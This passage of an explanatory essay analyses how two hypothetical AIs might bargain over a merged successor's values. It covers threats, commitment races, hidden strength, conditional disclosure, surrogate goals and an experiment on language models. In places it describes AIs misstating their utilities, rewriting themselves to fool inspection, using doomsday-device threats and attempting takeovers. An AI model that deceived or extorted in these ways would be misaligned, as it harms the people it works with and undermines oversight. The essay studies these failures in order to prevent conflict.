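More seriously, the rule only resists weapons that do the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose P can surrender, which gives T all the matter, and T builds a device that destroys everything if P fights but does nothing if P surrenders. P now gets nothing either way, so T can get it to surrender by offering almost nothing, and can extract the full 1. Paperclips' share falls from 60% to 30%. If P builds a similar device, the split becomes even. T can never extract more than its own best outcome, however horrible the device. But this kind of threat matters most here, because a threat to attack unless P agrees to a merger is conditional.

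Parties who can't make side payments look for a ROSE point instead. At this split, each gives up the same amount, measured with the successor's weights, compared with the most it could get without driving the other to war. With the usual square-root utilities, P could get at most 0.92 and T at most 0.80, and the ROSE point gives paperclips 60.5% of the matter. A worse fallback moves the ROSE point only if it raises the most that one party can ask for. If T's weapon lowers the war payoffs to 0.2 and 0.3, P would accept a harsher deal to avoid war, so T can ask for more, and the paperclips' share falls to 47%.

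Some frontiers have several ROSE points, and the parties may prefer different ones. All of them are better for both parties than a coin toss that lets the winner choose any split the loser won't fight over. The coin toss is worth 0.76 to P and 0.60 to T. To beat it for both, a split must give paperclips between 57.5% and 64% of the matter, a much narrower range than the original 36% to 84%.

Diffractor suggests treating the choice between ROSE points as a new bargaining problem and solving it by the same rule, with each completed round guaranteeing both sides more than the last. A commenter asked what would stop an obstinate party from threatening to destroy everything over the small amount still in dispute. Diffractor answered that such a party should gain nothing by the threat, which requires the other side to be willing to refuse. It is also unproven that the rounds converge as hoped.

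### A baseline without force

Moral philosophers and economists have tried to choose the baseline directly. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan described an anarchy in which each person divides their effort between producing, raiding and defending until no change would make them better off. He took what people could then hold by force as the starting point for a social contract, which might begin with an agreement to disarm.

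David Gauthier rejected this starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His proviso forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, unless they must do so to avoid worsening their own. I worsen your position if I leave you worse off than you could have expected to be in my absence. The baseline for bargaining must exclude any gains made by violating the proviso.

Suppose P and T originally held half the matter each, P then seized a tenth of the total from T, and each now spends half its holding on defence. Buchanan's baseline leaves P with 30% of the matter and T with 20%, as in the earlier deadlock example, and paperclips again get 55%. Gauthier would undo both the seizure and the defence spending it made necessary, returning the AIs to an even split.

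Gauthier also had a practical argument. He imagined masters who free their slaves on the understanding that the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. The masters would save the cost of coercion and the slaves would no longer be beaten, so both sides seem to gain. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, so a bargain based on coercion may not last after the coercion ends.

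This is a good argument about people who go on living side by side, but it is weaker for a merger, because T can't withdraw its labour from a successor that already holds everything T owned. Merging is attractive because nobody is left to break the deal, but that would also protect a deal made under threat.

The proviso also gives little guidance about matter that nobody owns yet. Each AI could have had all of it if the other were absent, so each worsens the other's position by taking any. The exception for avoiding a loss doesn't help much, since both AIs can appeal to it.

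Critch returned to the problem of the missing baseline in a 2022 essay on boundaries. He argues that utility theory has no concept of a boundary between agents, like the membrane between a cell and its surroundings. The disagreement point could be defined as a situation where neither party crosses the other's boundary. Attacking P's factories would cross P's boundary, so it couldn't count as T's fallback, but declining to trade could.

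Two AIs with no shared morality might find a physical border easier to recognise than a history of wrongs. But a border protects whoever holds the territory now, including P if it seized some of its territory last year. It also doesn't protect unclaimed matter, which T could burn without entering P's territory. The AIs would first have to agree on where the borders are, and each would prefer to extend its own.

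### Refusing to give in

None of these baselines can help P unless T accepts it. A policy of never giving in to threats is different, because P can adopt it alone. If T is sure that P will stick to it, T has no reason to commit to firing.

P needs a way to recognise a threat, and an obvious test is whether T would make the same plan if it knew that P wouldn't give in. T's weapon fails this test, but an ordinary war passes it when P offers so little that T would rather fight.

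But the test also counts ordinary haggling as a threat. Suppose P offers a split with 60.9% for paperclips and T says it will fight unless it gets half. T would rather have the 39.1% on offer than a war, so it wouldn't fight if it expected P to stand firm, which makes its demand a threat by the test. P would also rather have half than a war, so its insistence on 60.9% is a threat too. Two AIs that both follow the policy could end up fighting over 11 percentage points of matter because each believes the other is extorting it, just as two drivers who follow the policy in Chicken both go straight.

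Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, suggested a softer policy of refusing unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose Bob thinks he and Alice should split $100 evenly, and Alice proposes to keep $60. If Bob accepts with a probability just below five sixths, Alice can expect slightly less than $50, so she would have done better to propose an even split. Most deals still go through, even when the two honestly disagree about what is fair.

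The policy leads to war more often when the greedy party has a good fallback. If T thinks an even split is fair and P demands 60.9%, T has to hold P's expected utility to 0.707. P gets 0.78 if T accepts and 0.6 if they fight, so T can accept no more than 59% of the time. A fairly mild disagreement about fairness leads to war in about two cases out of five.

Refusal also means that threats will sometimes be carried out. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider how much harm this could do when groups with different values trade with each other. They are generally hopeful about such trades. A group that wants a pleasant life in the Milky Way and a group that wants as much happiness as possible could divide the galaxies and both get nearly everything they want. But suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to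 mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

Even rare failures could do great harm. *Convergence and Compromise* calculates in a footnote that if people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, the value of the future would fall by at most two percentage points, provided bad things weigh no more than good ones. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the future as a whole would be worse than nothing. The worst outcome for P or T is a world without its product. An AI whose main goal was to prevent suffering would have much more to fear from a hostile bargaining partner.

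Giving in to threats also does harm. Forethought points out that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. Laws against blackmail and duress offer only limited reassurance, because they forbid many threats but still allow some that destroy value. Forethought takes this as a sign that it may be very hard to draw the line objectively. In a forum summary of Forethought's essay, Will MacAskill lists threats among three big challenges for moral compromise and says they might be quite hard to prevent. Forethought acknowledges that it hasn't studied the subject closely.

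### Agreeing on a rule before arming

If the parties can't keep threats out of a bargain, they might choose a rule that gives threats less influence. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied how this would affect how much the parties arm. In their model, two agents claim the same piece of land. Each also has some secure land of its own and divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. The guns determine who would probably win a fight. Once both have armed, they divide the disputed land by a rule they knew in advance.

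Of the three rules compared, splitting the surplus gives both agents the same gain over fighting. Equal sacrifice makes both give up the same amount from their best possible outcome, in which the other agent gets only what it would get by fighting. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lies between these two.

When the agents are identical, they always divide the land evenly, so the guns cancel out and are wasted. The agents build the most guns if they expect to split the surplus, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and fewest under equal sacrifice, so both are best off with equal sacrifice. If they split the surplus, an extra gun raises its owner's claim directly, while both agents share the resulting loss of surplus. Under equal sacrifice, an extra gun reduces the most its owner could hope to get, and it helps its owner only by reducing the most the other agent could hope to get.

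The ranking can fail when agents are unequal, though numerical examples suggest that the differences have to be large. Anbarci and colleagues left out the Nash solution because it was hard to compare analytically, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai-Smorodinsky.

The theorem ranks the rules without showing how much they differ. A simpler model in Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, makes it possible to estimate the size of the effect. Each side's share of a prize is

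g × (its arms / total arms) + (1 − g) / 2,

so g measures how much the rule responds to arms. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of arms costs 1. When both sides have e units, one more unit raises a side's share by about g / 4e, which is worth 25g / e. They stop arming when this equals the cost of 1, so each buys 25g units. If the rule follows the odds of winning exactly (g = 1), the two sides together spend half the prize on arms. If it ignores arms (g = 0), they spend nothing. Skaperdas shows that, in this model, g equals the fraction of the prize that would survive a war under any symmetric bargaining solution, including Nash's. If war would destroy half the prize, the two sides therefore spend a quarter of it preparing for a war they never fight.

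No rule in this literature prevents arming in all conditions. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to parties who can also trade. It finds that equal sacrifice and splitting the surplus can each support peace without any arms if the gains from trade are large, but both lead to some arming if the gains are small. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming.

P and T can use the same comparison. The table shows how much of the matter goes to paperclips under each rule, first with an ordinary war as the fallback and then with T's weapon.

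| Rule | Ordinary war (0.6, 0.4) | T's weapon (0.2, 0.3) | Points lost to the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 64.0% | 42.9% | 21.1 |
| Nash | 60.9% | 45.7% | 15.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 60.7% | 46.3% | 14.4 |
| ROSE point | 60.5% | 47.1% | 13.4 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58.2% | 48.2% | 10.0 |

Equal sacrifice cuts the weapon's effect by more than half compared with splitting the surplus, but it needs a common unit of payoff. In the model of Anbarci and colleagues, both agents produce the same good, so a unit of payoff means the same thing for both. P and T have only their separate utility scales. If T doubled the numbers on its utility scale before an ordinary war, equal sacrifice would cut paperclips' share from 58% to 51%. The ROSE point avoids this problem by using the successor's own weights, but it gives up some of the resistance to threats.

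The two AIs also disagree about which rule to use, and their preferences depend on who has the better threat. Before T has its weapon, P is the stronger side and wants to split the surplus, while T wants equal sacrifice. Once T has the weapon, they swap positions. As with the neutral scales, they would have had to agree on a rule before either knew who would be stronger.

So none of these proposals removes the bargaining. But with either fallback, the choice of rule moves the split by less than six percentage points, while the weapon moves it by at least ten under every rule. P therefore gains more from an agreement to ignore the weapon than from getting its favourite rule. Under the Nash solution, such an agreement would give P 15 percentage points more of the matter, but T has no reason to sign it unless P offers something in return or convinces T that P would rather fight than give in.

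## Can the parties fail to agree on weights?

So far, P and T have both known that P would win a war with probability 0.6, so they could find a deal that both preferred to fighting. Optimists about merging expect advanced AIs to share this kind of knowledge, because if two agents disagree about who would probably win, at least one of them is wrong, and very intelligent agents shouldn't stay wrong about something so important. Instead of fighting, the AIs would predict the war's outcome and build a successor whose weights match the prediction.

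Human governments also have good reasons to look for such deals, but they still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how this can happen even when both sides' leaders are rational.

### Which causes of war could a merger remove?

P and T have a range of deals that both prefer to war. Fearon shows that the same is true of any two parties who agree about the odds of a costly war, can divide the stakes and don't enjoy gambling. A party's hope of gaining from a war therefore can't explain the war without a further reason why the two sides didn't settle on one of those deals.

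One possible reason is that the stakes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation, because the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. As with the ten-sided die, a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. A merger removes that problem, because neither parent is left to challenge the outcome.

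The parties can also fail to agree because they can't bind themselves to keep a deal. Suppose P's chance of winning a war is 60% today but will fall to 30% next year, and neither AI will have used any of the matter by then. T could promise P 61% of the matter, but next year it could reopen the talks, and the Nash solution would then give P only 28%. P values that at 0.53, less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks, even though T would gladly have kept the original deal in exchange for peace. An immediate merger solves this problem because T's growing strength goes to the successor, but it also raises the stakes of the one remaining negotiation because the merger is permanent.

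Fearon's other explanation is that each side has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. A merger doesn't remove this cause, because the parents have to agree on the weights before they pool what they know.

### When both sides expect to win

Let p be P's estimate of its own chance of winning and r be T's estimate of its own chance. P's utility is the square root of its share, so it wants at least p² of the matter, and T wants at least r². Weights that both accept exist only if

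p² + r² ≤ 1.

When the AIs agree about the odds, p and r add up to 1 and the condition always holds. The table shows what happens when they are jointly overconfident.

| P's estimate of its odds | T's estimate of its odds | p² + r² | Paperclip shares that both accept | Weights on P that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 36% to 84% | 0.429 to 0.696 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 49% to 75% | 0.495 to 0.634 |
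| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 49% to 51% | 0.495 to 0.505 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.13 | none | none |

In the last row, P insists on at least 64% for paperclips and T won't allow more than 51%, so they can't agree. In the row above, each AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, but they can still barely make a deal because both dislike gambling. If they valued matter in proportion to its amount and war destroyed nothing, they could make a deal only if p + r ≤ 1, so any joint overconfidence would prevent one.

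If war would be destructive, the AIs can be more overconfident and still reach a deal. If only a fraction k of the matter survives, the condition for P and T becomes k(p² + r²) ≤ 1. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.7, a war that destroys 12% of the matter makes a deal possible again. If it destroyed half, even two AIs that were both certain of victory could agree on an even split. This helps the optimists, because if war would destroy most of what the AIs are fighting over, overconfidence about winning could not rule out every deal. But the AIs would also have to agree about how destructive the war would be.

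Overconfidence can make agreement harder even when acceptable weights exist. With estimates of 0.7 and 0.5, P calculates that the Nash solution gives paperclips 72% of the matter, while T calculates 50%. Both would prefer either split to war, but each has a reason to think the other is asking for too much. In *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, Crawford (1980) examined an alternative justification for Nash's solution that assumes both parties see the losses from disagreement in the same way. If the parties are optimistic in a certain sense, small departures from that assumption can drastically change the theory's conclusions.

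It isn't obvious how two rational AIs could disagree about the odds. Harsanyi argued that rational agents with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and Fearon concludes that any disagreement between them must come from private information. Fearon finds it plausible that military analysts with the same information may also disagree because wars are complicated, but he counts this as a limit on their rationality. Advanced AIs might make fewer mistakes of this kind than people do, but a war between them could be much harder to predict than a war between two countries.

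### Why not just tell each other?

If T has private information about its strength, P can't rely on T's report of it, because a weak T would also claim to be strong.

Suppose T would win a war with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.8 if it is strong, and only T knows which it is. P can make one final offer. If P offers T 64% of the matter, T accepts either way and P gets a utility of 0.6. If P offers 16%, only a weak T accepts, and P gets 0.92. A strong T rejects the offer and fights a war that P will probably lose, so P's expected utility is only 0.2.

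If P thinks there is a one-in-four chance that T is strong, the low offer is worth 0.74 to P on average, so P makes it. One time in four, T is strong and the offer leads to war. P would make the low offer whenever the chance of a strong T was below about 44%. Neither AI has made a mistake, and both know that some peaceful deal would have been better than fighting a strong T.

A strong T would like to prove its strength, but P might learn from the proof how to defend itself. Fearon's notes quote the historian Ian Nish, who wrote that many Russians looked down on the Japanese army before the two countries went to war in 1904. Nish suggested that the army's secrecy might have been the reason. Japan might have got better terms by showing what its forces could do, but doing so would have given Russia time to prepare.

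In the example, P can be sure of avoiding war only by offering 64%, which gives a weak T the same share as a strong one. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) proves a similar general result for problems where the frontier is straight or the parties' fallback payoffs are independent of each other. If fallback payoffs are private and the parties always reach an efficient deal, a party's expected payoff from the deal doesn't depend on its own fallback payoff.

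This complicates the claim that power decides the successor's values. Strength that both sides can see affects the weights without any fighting, but under the conditions of this result, hidden strength can affect them only if the talks sometimes fail.

### Lying about goals

The parties may also hide what they want. With war payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4, T got a larger share under the Nash solution when it valued matter in proportion to its amount, because it was less afraid of gambling on a war. Either party could get the same benefit by falsely claiming to value matter this way. The table gives paperclips' share of the matter for each pair of claims.

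| | T reports its true utility | T claims to value matter in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| P reports its true utility | 61% | 48% |
| P claims to value matter in proportion | 73% | 60% |

Each AI does better by lying, whatever the other reports. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) attributes the general result partly to *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979). The result applies when parties know how the others rank sure outcomes but not how they feel about risk. Under the Nash solution, each party always does best by reporting the least risk aversion consistent with its ranking. If they are dividing a single good, they end up with equal shares.

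P and T don't get equal shares here because P has the better fallback. If failed talks were worth nothing to either of them, they would split the matter evenly. A party that really does dislike risk could gain by lying about its utility. If P had its usual utility and T honestly valued matter in proportion to its amount, truthful reports would give paperclips only a third of the matter, and P could raise that to half by lying.

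When both AIs lie in the example, paperclips get 60% of the matter instead of 61%, so the lies almost cancel out, but they still do some harm. If both reports were true, the 60% split would be the only one that neither AI considered worse than war, so even a slight disagreement about the odds would seem to rule out a deal. If the parents build the false reports into the successor, it will also be indifferent between giving paperclips 60% of the matter for certain and taking a 60% chance of giving them everything, even though P's true utility is 0.77 from the first and 0.6 from the second.

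AIs that can read each other's code might detect a false report. But P could make its report true by rewriting itself before the inspection to value matter in proportion to its quantity. A person who gave up their fear of gambling might later regret it. P would have little time for regret because it is about to hand everything to a successor, but the successor would inherit its new attitude to gambling.

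With several goods, the parties can also lie about which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied this for a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Sobel shows that when both parties can distort their utilities, an equilibrium is the outcome they would reach by splitting every good equally and then trading at market prices. In the example with iron and brass, P would start with half of each metal and swap its brass for T's iron, one for one. Each AI would end up with the metal it can use best, so nothing would be wasted despite the lies.

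This is only partly reassuring, because the parties might reach a different equilibrium, and Kıbrıs notes that manipulation can lead to outcomes that aren't Pareto-efficient. Kıbrıs also extends the analysis to parties who already own different amounts. The imaginary trade then starts from what each party owns, so an AI that holds more of the matter before the talks can expect more of it afterwards.

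### The race to commit

To merge, AIs must be able to bind themselves to a plan and prove they have done so. This ability would solve Fearon's commitment problem, but it would also let each AI bind itself to a demand before the talks begin.

Suppose P can build a machine that blocks any successor unless paperclips get 80% of the matter, and T can build one that requires 60% for thumbtacks. Each cell of the table gives paperclips' share, followed by the utilities of P and T.

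| | T stays flexible | T commits to 60% for thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| P stays flexible | 61% (0.78, 0.63) | 40% (0.63, 0.77) |
| P commits to 80% for paperclips | 80% (0.89, 0.45) | war (0.60, 0.40) |

This is the game of Chicken again. If T sees that P has committed, T does better by giving in, which gets it 0.45, than by going to war. The same is true of P if T has committed, so each AI wants to commit first. If neither can see in time whether the other has committed, one equilibrium has P committing 76% of the time and T 78%. Both then commit and go to war in about 59% of cases, even though both know the odds of war and have reported their utilities truthfully.

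Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that consequentialist agents may want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too early can be disastrous. Consequentialists, in Kokotajlo's sense, don't care whether someone else's past malicious behaviour produced their present options. T therefore gives in to P's machine even though P built it to exploit T, and P can gain by building it quickly.

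Waiting to learn more can be a disadvantage in such a race. If P studies T's plans before choosing its own, it may find that T has already committed and that P would now do better to give in. If P can't see T's plans, T has less reason to commit in the first place. Two AIs that reason this way could make permanent demands while knowing very little about each other.

Some people expect that any AI clever enough to be dangerous will see this trap and avoid it. Others reply that an AI might already be in a race by the time it can change how it makes decisions, or that its human designers might have given it bad commitments. The optimists may be right about mature AIs, but an early mistake could still bind them, because a commitment forces others to give in only if the AI can't drop it after thinking it over.

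### Two ideas of fairness

Even if P and T are honest, agree about the odds and have made no commitments, they may disagree about what is fair. P might think it fair to split the surplus over war, which gives paperclips 64%, while T thinks the fair rule is equal sacrifice, which gives paperclips 58%.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem with small learning agents. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, both get nothing. Bach gives the larger total, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more. They could also choose by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average and maximises the product of their payoffs,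 as the Nash solution requires.

The researchers trained agents with methods meant to produce cooperation, then compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. They started with two games that have a single obvious way to cooperate: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat, and a game about collecting coins. Agents that had trained separately usually cooperated in these games.

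In Bach or Stravinsky and in a version of the coin game that involved bargaining, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents pursued the same standard of fairness and sharply when their standards differed. In the coin game, some agents treated a partner's different standard as cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable standards instead of a single one. When an agent noticed its partner following a different standard, it chose again at random from its own list, and punished only real cheating. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, the agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common.

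But flexible agents were easy to exploit. An agent that accepted either the outcome with the largest total or a more equal one got the more equal one if its partner accepted nothing else. Each side therefore has a reason to accept few standards of fairness and hope that the other accepts more, so choosing between standards can turn into another commitment race.

These agents were tiny by today's standards and played simple games in which they knew each other's payoffs. The experiments show how bargaining can fail, but not how often advanced AIs would fail in this way. Shared standards may also narrow the disagreement. Stastny and colleagues give an example with two outcomes, (15, 10) and (1, 11), and note that no impartial standard would favour the second. P and T might likewise agree to rule out the most extreme splits and disagree only about the middle of the range.

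### Sharing secrets on conditions

Private information can make agreement harder for trained agents too. In a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, a negotiating agent trained by trial and error failed to reach agreement with humans more often than one trained to imitate people. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite this result in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) and ask whether more transparent AIs could avoid such failures.

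If a strong T could let P inspect its forces, a weak T would gain little by staying silent, because P would take the silence as a sign of weakness. The ability to prove one's strength is often enough to produce full disclosure, but DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which it isn't. A country has a weak point in one of two places, and its rival would attack if it knew which. Inspectors who came to measure the army would also find the weak point, so the country may refuse to let them in even if its army is strong. The result can be a war that an inspection would have prevented.

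The proposed solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each party submits a device that first examines the others' devices, then reveals the party's secrets only if those devices will also reveal their parties' secrets and carry out the agreed plan. If a party submits any other kind of device, it learns nothing and the others punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could expect while being punished. These outcomes include efficient ones in which a party would have lied if simply asked for its secrets.

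Two programs that inspect each other could get stuck in a loop, each waiting for the other to decide. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs escape by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability, using a shared random signal to do so at the same time. This unconditional cooperation makes them slightly exploitable. To protect their secrets, two AIs could put copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies could read each other's code but would report only what their devices had agreed to reveal, and the box would erase its contents if a copy tried to leak anything else.

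This could help even when no fixed weights are acceptable to both sides. Suppose P puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and T puts its own at 0.7. They could agree to have the copies pool their information and work out the true odds, and then to set the weights by the Nash solution. If each is confident that the box will confirm its own estimate, P expects 82% of the matter, which is worth 0.91 to it instead of the 0.8 it expects from war, and T expects 72%, worth 0.85 instead of 0.7. Both would sign, although at least one will get less than it expects.

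DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an idealised standard and acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough for it. An AI would have to prove that the code it shares is the code that controls it, and reading that code might immediately reveal the AI's secrets to the other side. If different developers build the AIs without coordinating, one AI may be unable to tell whether the other's device is trustworthy. A neural network's commitments may be encoded in its parameters, where an outsider can't easily read them. AIs that could verify a jointly built successor would have solved some of these problems, but they would need to be transparent to each other earlier, while they were still rivals.

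Under conditional disclosure, the parties also have to choose a plan for the devices to carry out. The theorem covers a wide range of efficient outcomes and doesn't select one. DiGiovanni and Clifton, citing Stastny and colleagues, say that the parties will need to coordinate on an outcome or be flexible about it. Before the box could start, P and T would have to give it a rule for turning the odds into weights, so they would first have to agree on whether splitting the surplus or equal sacrifice is fairer.

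## Can the cost of failure be limited without agreeing on the weights?

P and T may end up at war because they hide their strength, make clashing commitments or disagree about fairness. They could try to make war less harmful instead of trying to rule it out. Each AI would make the same demands it would have made anyway, and they would agree only on what happens if the demands clash. Such an agreement doesn't involve weights, so they might accept it even if they can't agree on any.

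Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 and called it a safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines it as a change to the parties' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with, and makes someone better off in at least one case. An agreement to always give paperclips 60% of the matter fails this test. It is better for both AIs than war, but if P would otherwise have got 70%, it makes P worse off. An agreement that replaces war with something less destructive and changes nothing else passes the test.

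### Simulated conflict

Suppose P and T agree that if their talks fail, they will model the war instead of fighting it, and then honour the result. P still wins with probability 0.6 and the winner still takes everything, but there is more to take because they avoid the losses of a war.

| Matter a real war would destroy | Expected utilities from a real war (P, T) | Expected utilities from a simulated war (P, T) |
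|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.57, 0.38 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.42, 0.28 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.19, 0.13 | 0.60, 0.40 |

If a real war would destroy half the matter, the simulation raises each AI's expected utility by 41%. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, mentions single combat as a historical precedent in a 2026 research agenda, but expects important differences.

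The loser of a simulated war might start a real one, just as the country that lost the roll of the die could invade anyway. A merger solves this problem because P and T can hand everything to a successor that runs the simulation and then pursues only the winner's goal, so paperclips have a 60% chance of getting all the weight. But both AIs must trust the model of the war, and if they have military secrets, they may need something like the sealed box from the last section to run the simulation.

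### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal limits the damage from threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of two business rivals. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market, and an AI agent decides how Bob responds. Bob can tell the agent beforehand to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business doesn't suffer.

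P could protect itself from T's weapon in the same way. In an otherwise harmless war, the weapon would lower P's payoff from 0.6 to 0.2 and T's by 0.1. P could build an agent to negotiate for it, and make the agent object as much to T scrapping some of T's own machinery as to T firing the weapon. Scrapping the machinery would also lower T's payoff by 0.1. The agent accepts the same terms under either threat, and paperclips get 45.7% of the matter. Suppose the agent refuses one time in five. P then expects a utility of 0.58 if T threatens to fire the weapon, but 0.66 if T threatens to scrap the machinery, because P still gets 0.6 in a war where the weapon isn't fired. T expects 0.65 either way.

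The surrogate goal doesn't restore the weight that P lost because of the weapon. But T has no reason to object to it, while T would have reason to object to an agreement to ignore threats.

T also has no reason to prefer the new threat, because the original works equally well. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. Alternatively, the agent could give in less often to threats against P's real goal. But if T ignored the surrogate goal and threatened to fire, the agent's greater resistance could make T more likely to carry out the threat. Both versions require T to believe that P's agent cares about the machinery.

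### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could be made to treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn an equal amount of its own money. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

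They first had to correct two habits. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers added instructions to discourage both habits and then compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, in which they trained GPT-3.5 further on examples that matched its responses to the two kinds of threat;
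- three separate steps, in which a model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and answers the new version without seeing the original;
- the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

A good method should also leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, and measured how much each method changed the model's chance of trying to prevent the burning.

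| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Approximate change when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | poor | over 10 percentage points |
| Prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | poor | just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | best | about 9 points |
| Three separate steps | close second | at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning the rewriting step made little difference to the results. The simple prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because a question that contains no surrogate threat reaches the model unchanged. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, which left usable answers for only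 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These results are encouraging about how the target of a threat would behave, but the experiment didn't include a threatener who had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The scenarios were also simple, since each ordinary threat had an obvious substitute and the model could only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could also answer Alice's advertisements with its own, it isn't clear how it should respond when she threatens to burn money. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might need less help. But the Center on Long-Term Risk reported in 2026 that current models were still mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material.

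### Cheaper wars and higher demands

A safe Pareto improvement helps both AIs if they make the same demands as before. But an AI that expects only a simulated war has less to lose from an aggressive demand, so it has less reason to be careful, like a driver with good insurance.

The race to commit from the last section shows how important this can be. P can bind itself to demand 80% of the matter for paperclips, T can bind itself to demand 60% for thumbtacks, and neither sees the other's choice in time. Suppose a real war would destroy half the matter, and the AIs use the Nash solution if neither commits. The table shows the results in the equilibrium where both AIs choose at random whether to commit.

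| If the commitments clash | How often they clash | P's expected utility | T's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real war | 17% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Simulated war, with demands set as if it were real | 17% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Simulated war, with demands set in the knowledge that it is simulated | 59% | 0.67 | 0.49 |

In the last row, the AIs clash more than three times as often, and both do worse than if they had never thought of simulating the war. They should therefore aim for the second row, but each has to convince the other that its demands don't depend on the simulation.

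The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that a party might insist on before it joins. Participation independence requires the other side to make the same demands it would have made if the first party hadn't joined. Foreknowledge independence requires the other side to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the first party wouldn't join. In the last row of the table, neither AI reacts to the other's actual decision to join, so their demands satisfy the first condition but not the second. The Center isn't sure that the second condition is necessary, but both AIs lose without it in this example, which is one reason to want it.

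A surrogate goal might make the second condition easier to meet if P adopts it before deciding what to demand. P would then already care about T's machinery when choosing its demands, so it would have as much reason for caution as under a real threat. If P adds the surrogate goal afterward, it can choose its demands knowing that it won't suffer the consequences.

### A guaranteed minimum

Each AI must also want to join. DiGiovanni and colleagues study whether parties would want to when they act through computer programs that can read each other's code. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents negotiate over their successor's values. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it.

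Both agents can add a renegotiation clause to their programs. If only one agent does, it acts as before. If both do, they make the same demands as before, but if those demands clash, both attempt a takeover without using the doomsday device. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each party does at least as well by adding some clause of this kind, provided it believes nobody will punish it for doing so. The outcome improves if the clauses match and otherwise stays the same.

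But the parties may propose different improvements. To make a match more likely, each program can list several outcomes it would accept, and the programs then choose one that appears on both lists. It is hard to decide which outcomes a party can safely list.

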